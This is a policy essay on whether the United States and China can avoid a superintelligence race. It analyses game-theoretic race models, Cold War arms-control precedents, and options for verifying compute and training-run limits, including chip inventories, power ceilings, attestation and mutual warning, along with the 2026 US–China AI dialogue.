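*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), a preprint from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, models the same choice mathematically. Two states compete to build superintelligence, and each decides once whether to race or pause. A state that pauses takes every precaution and slows down but stays in the contest, and if both pause, the leader is still more likely to win. Racing raises a state's chance of winning, but a state that races and wins has a 15 percent chance of losing control, which is ruinous for both states. The 15 percent is a rough figure based on surveys of AI researchers.

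The result depends on four quantities:

- the gap in capability between the two states;
- the winner's advantage, *W*, which runs from 0, if losing safely is as good as winning, to 1, if the winner takes everything;
- the cost of losing control, *C*, on a scale where a safe win is worth 1;
- the uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence, or whether anyone can. When uncertainty is low, even a small lead almost decides the race.

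If the winner takes everything and the rival pauses, a state should pause too when

gain in its chance of winning from racing ≤ chance that it causes a catastrophe × (1 + *C*)

The 1 is there because a state that wins and then loses control forfeits the prize as well as suffering the harm.

When uncertainty is low, a laggard that would win 27 percent of the time if both sides made the same choice can raise its chance to 62 percent by racing while the leader pauses. It gains 35 percentage points but accepts a 9.3 percent chance of catastrophe (15 percent of 62). It will therefore pause only if *C* is at least 2.8, meaning it thinks losing control would be nearly three times as bad as winning would be good. A state that is further behind must fear losing control more before it will pause. If its chance is only 12 percent, racing can raise it to 38 percent with a 5.7 percent risk of catastrophe,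 so it will pause only if *C* is at least 3.6.

The formulas of Roussel and colleagues give four possible outcomes. The table shows the values of *C* that each outcome requires when *W* is 1 and uncertainty is low.

| Leader's chance of winning if both make the same choice | Both race ("Preemption") | Both pause or both race ("Trust") | Leader pauses, laggard races ("Subversion") | Both pause ("Safe Harmony") |
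|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | Below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | Never | Above 8.9 |
| 73 percent | Below 2.8 | 2.8 to 4.3 | Never | Above 4.3 |
| 88 percent | Below 1.4 | Never | 1.4 to 3.6 | Above 3.6 |

In Trust, each state would rather pause than race, but only if it believes that the other is pausing. Verification would help most here, because doubt about the other state is the only obstacle to a pause. In Subversion, the leader is so likely to win that it would rather be safe, and the laggard takes advantage of this by racing. Inspectors who confirmed that the leader had paused would not change the laggard's decision, since it races because it already expects the leader to pause.

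People may behave similarly. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of volunteers played rival technology companies over an average of ten rounds, choosing safe or unsafe development. The main finding was that falling behind drove players to develop unsafely. However, these were volunteers in a game, playing companies rather than states, so the result may not apply to governments.

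In the model, a wider gap makes the laggard less willing to accept limits, which counts against McGuire's expectation that it would make China more willing. The value of *C* needed for the laggard to join a pause rises from 1.6 in an even race to 3.6 when the leader wins 88 percent of the time. Over the same range, the value needed for the leader to pause while its rival races falls from 8.9 to 1.4. This supports Amodei's claim that a long lead would let democracies slow down, but not the hope that it would make China slow down too. McGuire could reply that the model leaves out the laggard's fear of detection and reprisal, on which his argument relies.

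The New Indian Express uses the model to argue that Amodei's essay describes Subversion, and that the way out is to raise the laggard's estimate of the danger, not to cut its supply of chips. The model has no separate variable for chips, but its measure of the gap includes computing power, so the formulas can be used to check this claim. If export controls widened the gap until the laggard had less than a 1 percent chance of winning a race in which both sides were equally cautious, the laggard would still need a *C* above 4 to pause. But its sprint would succeed only about 3 percent of the time, down from 38 percent. In the model, export controls therefore make the laggard's sprint much less likely to succeed without making the laggard want an agreement.

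The laggard is so reluctant because a pause in this model preserves the gap, as a freeze on chip stocks would. Suppose instead that an equal ceiling closed the gap and gave both states an even chance. A laggard that previously had a 12 percent chance would gladly sign, even if it thought AI was harmless. It could then raise its chance from 50 to 82 percent by racing in secret, and if nobody could detect this, it would do so whenever *C* was below 1.6. Dodge and Hochberg describe China as behaving this way, wanting the limit and intending to break it. The calculation shows that such a policy could be rational for a laggard with little fear of AI. The incentive to cheat is equally a reason for inspection, which Dodge and Hochberg have ruled out.

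A state that is behind will pause more readily under less extreme assumptions. If *W* is 0.7 instead of 1, the laggard with a 27 percent chance will pause when *C* is 1.7 instead of 2.8. Doubling the uncertainty while keeping the same gap in capability lowers the required *C* to 1.2, because a state that is unsure anyone can build superintelligence has less reason to risk disaster for it.

Roussel and colleagues argue that fear of losing control of AI is growing, so a moratorium may be closer than people assume. Their evidence consists largely of open letters, American opinion polls, a 2023 executive order by President Biden and the creation of safety institutes by Western and allied governments. Trump has since called fear of AI a hoax. They offer little evidence about what Chinese leaders believe, although China is the state that matters most for the laggard's choice. Two of the seven researchers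 work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on developing superintelligence. The preprint has not been peer reviewed, and its model treats the race as a single decision and leaves out verification.

### When knowing a rival's strength makes a race riskier

Under a verification-first agreement, each state would first learn how strong the other is. An older model, from *Racing to the Precipice* (2016) by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, suggests that this could be dangerous. In the model, teams differ in skill and each chooses how much care to take. Care slows a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus care wins, and the chance of disaster depends on how careful that team was. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found that the danger grows as teams learn more about each other's capabilities because, as Roussel and colleagues summarise it, competitors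 skimp on safety.

A two-team version shows why. Each team's skill is a random number between 0 and 1, its care runs from 0 (certain disaster) to 1 (perfect safety), and the winner takes everything. If both teams know that the leader is 0.3 ahead, the leader can set its care no higher than 0.3, because above that the other team could win by setting its own to 0. The chance of disaster is then 70 percent. The average gap is one-third, so the average risk when both teams know the gap is 67 percent. If neither team knows its own skill or its rival's, both do best to choose care of 0.5, and the risk is 50 percent.

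These averages combine very different results for close and lopsided races. With full information, the risk is 90 percent at a gap of 0.1 but 20 percent at a gap of 0.8, well below the risk when capabilities are unknown. Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager focus on this difference in their 2024 article, *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*. They compare races in which capabilities are unknown, known only to their owners, or public, and they vary how decisive a small lead is. Races are usually more dangerous when a small lead is more decisive. Rivals take more risks when disclosure shows that they are close, and fewer when it shows that they are far apart.

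The U-2 photographs are an example of the safer effect, because they helped Eisenhower resist demands for more bombers. Khrushchev's boasts about his missiles tended to have the opposite effect, because they made a lopsided race look close.

The effect of disclosure on an AI race therefore depends on what the states disclose. A chip inventory would probably show that the United States is far ahead, which should calm American officials if they think computing power decides the outcome. But it could alarm them if it revealed more smuggled chips than they had estimated. Test results from unreleased models might show a gap of only a few months, which would give both sides a reason to speed up and, if disclosure came well before any limit, time to do so.

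This objection to verification-first is weaker than it may appear. The United States and China already know a good deal about each other from public models and satellite images, so an inventory would only add to what they know. Neither of these earlier models includes a treaty, though Roussel and colleagues conjecture that uncertainty about the size of the gap would make a mutual pause stable under more conditions.

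The models also treat all information as information about strength, but states in the Trust outcome need to know whether the other side has stopped. A chip inventory reveals strength, while proof that the chips are idle, or workload attestation, mainly reveals conduct. A laggard worried about exposing its weakness would prefer to begin with evidence about conduct, but inventories will probably be ready first.

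China also might not give up the race if an inventory confirmed how few chips it had. In the model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, a team that is far enough behind cannot win, so the leader can be careful without risking its lead. In the KU Leuven model, the laggard always has some chance of winning by luck, and a state that is far behind is the most willing to gamble on that chance. Chinese companies have stayed close behind with far less computation, so officials in Beijing could still think the race worth running even knowing their deficit in chips.

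## Agreements in which neither side has to go first

Whether verification or limits come first, one government takes a risk before it gets anything in return. In 1963 and again in 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union avoided this by agreeing to limit only what each could observe without entering the other's territory. The agreements did not settle the dispute over inspection, and much of the arms race continued as before.

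### The test-ban talks and the treaty of 1963

In the summer of 1958 scientists from both alliances designed a system for detecting nuclear explosions, with about 170 stations on land and ten on ships. Inspectors would visit the sites of some tremors that the instruments could not identify. Formal talks on a test ban opened in Geneva that October, and within days the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had all stopped testing. In practice the halt put limits first, since no inspectors were at work, and it lasted until the Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961.

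The talks stalled over inspection visits. According to TIME's *INSPECTION*, the West would sign nothing unless inspectors could go inside the Soviet Union, and Gromyko, by then foreign minister, replied that Western instruments could detect blasts from thousands of miles away. His argument was good for explosions in the atmosphere but weaker for small underground ones, which seismographs could not always distinguish from earthquakes.

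By early 1963 Khrushchev was offering three on-site inspections a year and the United States was asking for seven. Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative* that both numbers were political judgements about how much uncertainty a government should accept, not findings from seismology. If seismographs recorded 100 unexplained tremors in a year, ten of them secret tests, and inspectors chose sites at random, three visits would give them a 27 percent chance of finding at least one test, and seven would give them 53 percent. Real inspectors would have done better by picking the most suspicious tremors, but no instrument could determine what chance was good enough for either government.

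The treaty the three governments signed in August 1963 banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. It left out underground tests, the only kind that required on-site inspections to verify, and created no inspection body. The United States and the Soviet Union each conducted more tests after the treaty than before it, nearly all of them underground.

### SALT and the missile launcher

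The agreements of May 1972 followed the same method. One restricted defences against missiles, and the other froze the number of long-range missile launchers for five years. Each government used its own satellites to check the other, so neither had to show the other anything. Both promised not to interfere with each other's satellites or deliberately hide weapons from them.

Negotiators limited launchers because satellites could count them, although the danger came from the warheads. One missile could carry several warheads, so both countries added thousands during the 1970s without breaking the freeze. Another weakness was that the agreement did not prohibit mobile launchers. The Soviet Union would not agree to ban them, so the United States declared on its own that it would regard their deployment as inconsistent with the agreement's aims.

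### An AI limit that satellites could check

A satellite can photograph a data centre's buildings, cooling equipment and power supply, but not its workloads. Amodei takes SALT as his model, so he would need a unit that satellites can check, as they checked missile launchers under SALT. The closest equivalent for a data centre is its electrical capacity.

The trouble is that a limit in megawatts would be very loose. A ceiling of 1,000 megawatts per site would be slightly below the capacity of the largest American site. Based on Epoch AI's figures for Colossus 2, a 1,000-megawatt site with American chips would have the computing power of about 1.2 million H100s. At 40 percent utilisation, it could perform 3.8 × 10^27 FLOP in 90 days, more than seven times the estimated size of Grok 4's training run. It could pass the MIRI draft's threshold of 10^24 FLOP in 34 minutes.

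At the same utilisation, keeping every site below 10^26 FLOP in 90 days would require a ceiling of about 26 megawatts. Satellites could still find sites of that size, but the ceiling would close most large data centres, including those that only serve customers. Developers could also train one model across several permitted sites.

An equal ceiling on power would not affect both sides equally either. Judging by Horinger, Huawei's chips do about 40 percent as much computing per watt as the American chips at Colossus 2, so an American site would have about 2.5 times the computing capacity at the same power. The ceiling would also weaken every year as chips became more efficient.

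National technical means can remove the dispute over who discloses first, but the two governments would still have to agree on the level of the limit, which determines who gives up more. A ceiling of 1,000 megawatts would at first restrict only the United States, since the largest Chinese site that Epoch AI has listed draws 170. A freeze on total capacity would preserve the American lead.

The 1963 treaty suggests a different kind of limit, on what companies release. If both governments banned the public release of models that help people make biological weapons, each could test the other's public models without asking permission. Companies could still keep such models for internal use, as the nuclear powers moved their tests underground.

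### Matching each disclosure to a limit

The McCloy–Zorin statement of 1961 proposed another way to avoid having one side go first, which was to increase international control as disarmament proceeded. Training limits suit this approach fairly well, because a high cap requires less disclosure than a low one. In a hypothetical sequence of such steps, each limit and the disclosure it requires would take effect on the same day.

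| Step | What both states disclose | What both states accept |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Locations and capacity of large data centres | Notice of runs above 10^26 FLOP |
| 2 | Chip inventories, one region at a time | A cap of 10^27 FLOP on one run |
| 3 | Power readings and workload attestation | A cap of 10^26 FLOP on one run |

In the second step, the cap would mostly restrict American companies, while the inventory would mostly expose China, which may have smuggled chips to hide. Each government would get what it wanted from the other at the same time.

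A state can resume large training runs the day an agreement collapses, but it cannot take back a chip inventory it has already disclosed. The state that gives up more secrets therefore runs the greater risk, even in a simultaneous exchange. A chip count would soon be out of date because new chips are adding computing power so fast, but serial numbers that led investigators to a smuggler would stay useful for longer.

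The American disarmament outline of April 1962 proposed a way to reduce this risk. Each country would divide its territory into zones and declare the total of its weapons in each, without saying where they were. Inspectors would enter a zone and check the declaration only after that zone had been selected. A government that did not know which zone would come next would have reason to declare all of them honestly.

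Now imagine that a state divides its territory into ten regions and hides chips in three of them. If the other side picks three regions at random and searches them thoroughly, the chance that it finds some of the hidden chips is

1 − (7/10 × 6/9 × 5/8) ≈ 0.71

In the first example based on Coe and Vaynman's theory, cheating was no longer worthwhile once the chance of detection reached 60 percent. Inspecting three of the ten regions would raise the chance above that, while keeping the locations of chips in the other seven secret. But if the state had put all its hidden chips in one region, the chance would be only 30 percent. The state would also have to stop moving chips between regions as soon as the other side announced which ones it would inspect.

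### Daley's proposal for mutual warning

Daley considers an agreement with no cap. The United States and China would have to declare in advance any training run above a certain size on chips covered by the agreement. They could then proceed, and only an undeclared or unmonitored run would be a violation. He presents this as a test case for thinking about verification, not as a treaty ready to sign.

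National law would require AI laboratories, cloud companies and operators of large clusters to keep tamper-evident records. A jointly controlled technical secretariat would receive a narrow selection of these records and compare it with chip inventories and other monitoring. If it found signs of a violation, it could ask for *managed access*, a visit under rules that protect unrelated secrets. The two governments would agree beforehand on what counted as a serious breach and on the consequences, perhaps closer inspection or a loss of market access.

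Requiring notice without setting a limit has a nuclear precedent. In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to give each other at least 24 hours' notice of long-range ballistic missile launches, without limiting the number of launches. Each had satellites that could detect a launch within minutes, so cheating was easy to notice, whereas an undeclared AI training run would be harder to detect.

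How soon the other side found out would also matter. In the earlier worked example, the data centre with 100,000 chips would pass 10^26 FLOP on day 29 of its 90-day run. If inspectors took another two months to notice, the model would be nearly finished. Daley says a system that finds a run only after someone has trained and copied the model gives "information, not a warning", so he wants attestation during training and a fast procedure for challenges.

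Mutual warning would partly avoid the choice between verification and limits, because it would forbid only secrecy about large runs. Someone would still have to compile the inventories before the secretariat could check declarations against them. A government that wanted limits first could see this as verification first without the limits.

Daley thinks the bargain is plausible if both states expect to keep developing AI, if neither believes that a small temporary lead would become a lasting monopoly, and if the burden of responding to a surprise would outweigh the benefit of secrecy. A leading state that expected such a monopoly would refuse, but a state that was behind might still welcome warning. China might therefore find the idea more attractive than the United States would, although people usually expect China to be the one that objects to disclosure.

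### Separating compliance data from secrets

Daley's main technical requirement is *filterability*. Inspectors should receive evidence of compliance that is technically separate from a country's other secrets, and the inspected country should be able to check what the inspectors collected, kept and passed on. Inspectors' promises to ignore what they were not supposed to see would not be enough.

Workload attestation could help once it is secure, since a chip might report only whether a training run stayed below the cap. But if an inspector could keep changing the threshold in the question, ten yes-or-no answers could narrow the size of a run to about a thousandth of the original range, so the agreement would have to fix the question. It could also require one answer a month on a fixed date, whether or not a company had trained anything, because answers given after each run would reveal how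 often the company ran large experiments.

According to Daley, researchers have shown how to measure and reduce such leaks in six narrow verification tasks. He considers it unproven that the same methods could work across a whole agreement against a hostile state. The agreement also could not stop intelligence agencies from combining the answers with satellite images, hiring records and data on chip shipments.

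Attestation is a better substitute for network taps than for inspectors. It could reduce what a rival learned about a registered chip's work, but it could not find an unregistered data centre. A failed or missing report would also lead to a request for access, so both governments would need to agree in advance on visits that they hoped never to use.

### Why better monitoring can mean better spying

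Daley accepts that satellites and remote sensors can let states verify more while intruding less, which might ease the dispute. But Daley also argues that the AI systems that find a forbidden training run can extract secrets from harmless-looking records. A history of chip failures, for example, might show how reliable a country's computing is. A state also has to consider what a rival's future systems could learn from data that it stores today.

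He describes a cycle in which fear of spying leads a government to release less data, which leaves more doubt about compliance. The agreement's opponents in the other country use that doubt to demand stricter verification, which revives the fear of spying.

The test-ban talks went through part of this cycle. Scientists realised that a country could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. How much this would help a country cheat depended on geology, engineering and the other traces the work would leave. Opponents of a ban chose the assumptions most favourable to cheating and treated any remaining possibility of it as a reason to reject the ban. Daley expects similar arguments over the size of undeclared training run that monitors must be able to detect.

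His argument shows only that better analysis can make an agreement harder. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, better analysis makes collateral information more valuable, so a state can safely accept less inspection. But it may also let inspectors reach the necessary chance of detection with less data. Which effect is larger depends on how well the data can be filtered. Both countries will also improve their intelligence analysis with or without a treaty, so the fair comparison is between what they would learn with inspection and what they would learn without it.

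Daley advises beginning joint testing before either government has fixed its position. Experts would agree on what a cheat could do, try to defeat candidate systems, and publish how uncertain the results were without explaining the ways to cheat. The Group of Scientific Experts did comparable work on nuclear tests for two decades before the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. AI is changing too fast for that schedule, so Daley suggests short rounds of testing that could start unofficially or separately in each country.

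### What Washington and Beijing agreed in September 2026

American and Chinese officials discussed AI during trade talks in the United States shortly before Xi's state visit in September. The session was part of the two countries' economic and trade consultation mechanism. Bessent led the American side and Vice-Premier He Lifeng the Chinese side. According to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026), China's commerce ministry called this the two countries' first dialogue on AI. However, the Biden administration had held official talks with China on AI in 2024.

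The two governments then published almost identical accounts of what their presidents had agreed. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) quotes the White House fact sheet, which announced a dialogue on the "risks and benefits" of the technology, with another exchange by November, and a channel for communicating about incidents. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) lists the same two measures and the same month. The White House called the technology "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term, while Xinhua called it "artificial intelligence".

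Neither government defined "incident". Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, adds that it was unclear what each side would have to tell the other. Stan reports that before the summit the United States had proposed alerts for incidents that threatened national security. Kratsios, the White House science adviser, warned that the dialogue must not drift towards global governance of AI, which he had rejected a year earlier.

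Bessent described the dialogue more fully in a speech on 10 November. He expected the two sides to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in charge of the technology, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The dialogue was also supposed to prevent misunderstandings between the two systems. His list covers how developers test their models, but not how many chips they have or how large a model they may train.

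### The Shenzhen understanding

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions autonomously. VOA reports that the understanding did not appear in any written statement after the talks.

The Chinese account was more general. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes a Xinhua report that Xi said the two countries should prevent security risks from AI and keep it under human control. The Chinese foreign ministry's summary named no restrictions on military systems, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. That article also cites a narrower precedent from November 2024, when Xi and President Biden agreed that people should control decisions to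 use nuclear weapons.

If Bessent described the understanding accurately, it sets a limit without inspection. The limit covers how armed forces use AI and would not stop either country from training a model of any size. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government had explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Monitoring would be very hard, because an outside observer cannot tell whether an officer considered a machine's recommendation before approving it.

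The American government was evidently willing to skip verification here, perhaps because the promise didn't require it to give up any system or delay any project, and it had its own reasons to keep officers in charge. The early Cold War insistence on inspection concerned weapons that could have changed the balance of power if hidden. A cap on training would be closer to that case.

Trump also told reporters that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but he refused to accept rules that would destroy "trillions of dollars of value" (Frudd, 2026, *Bessent*). He named no rule, and he would probably reject a training limit that held back American companies.

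Another session of the dialogue was due by the end of November. 聯合新聞網 reported on 21 November that the two sides had set it for the 27th, but it is unclear whether it took place.

### Whether these talks could lead to disclosure or limits

None of these arrangements requires either country to disclose its chips or restrict a training run, but they might help prepare for such measures. The exchange on testing could do so because governments that wanted to limit dangerous models would first need to agree on how to recognise one. Gilad Abiri, in an opinion article for the Chinese outlet Caixin, proposes that the next subject should be what developers must do before they release a system.

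Sheehan expects less. Under what he calls "AI safety in parallel", each country would reduce risks for its own reasons, whatever the other did, and binding agreements would be a bonus. He favours sharing a technique even with a rival if it makes models much safer and only slightly more capable. Talks would let each side judge how seriously the other's experts had thought about a danger. Neither side has to go first under this approach, because neither's conduct depends on the other's. For the same reason, neither government has much incentive to build the inspection system that a binding limit would need.

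The incident channel could lead more directly to compute transparency. If the two governments drew up a list of events to report, they could later add unusually large training runs, creating a voluntary form of Daley's warning system. But reporting a past accident is easier than announcing a valuable project in advance, and each government can decide what to leave out.

History gives only weak support for expecting one agreement to lead to another. Washington and Moscow agreed on a direct communications link in June 1963 and signed the test-ban treaty less than seven weeks later, but they had been negotiating over nuclear tests for almost five years. The first SALT agreements came nine years after the treaty. American and Chinese officials have not begun to negotiate over AI training.

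Putting the AI dialogue inside the trade mechanism could help, because the officials there already discuss tariffs and other trade restrictions and may be well placed to consider a promise not to use a chip inventory to enforce export controls. It could also hurt, because they might trade safety measures for chips, the kind of bargain Sheehan warns against. The new American restrictions on chips rented abroad came only three days before the Shenzhen meeting, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Bessent said the military understanding would not affect the two countries' competition.

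Military contacts have also grown, with talks on crisis communication in Washington and on safety at sea in Shanghai in November. But The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) reports that even a memorandum on preventing accidents was moving slowly because American officials disagreed about it. An exchange of chip inventories would involve far more valuable secrets. Trump and Xi are expected to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami, where a shared definition of an AI incident would be a more realistic aim than any limit on training.
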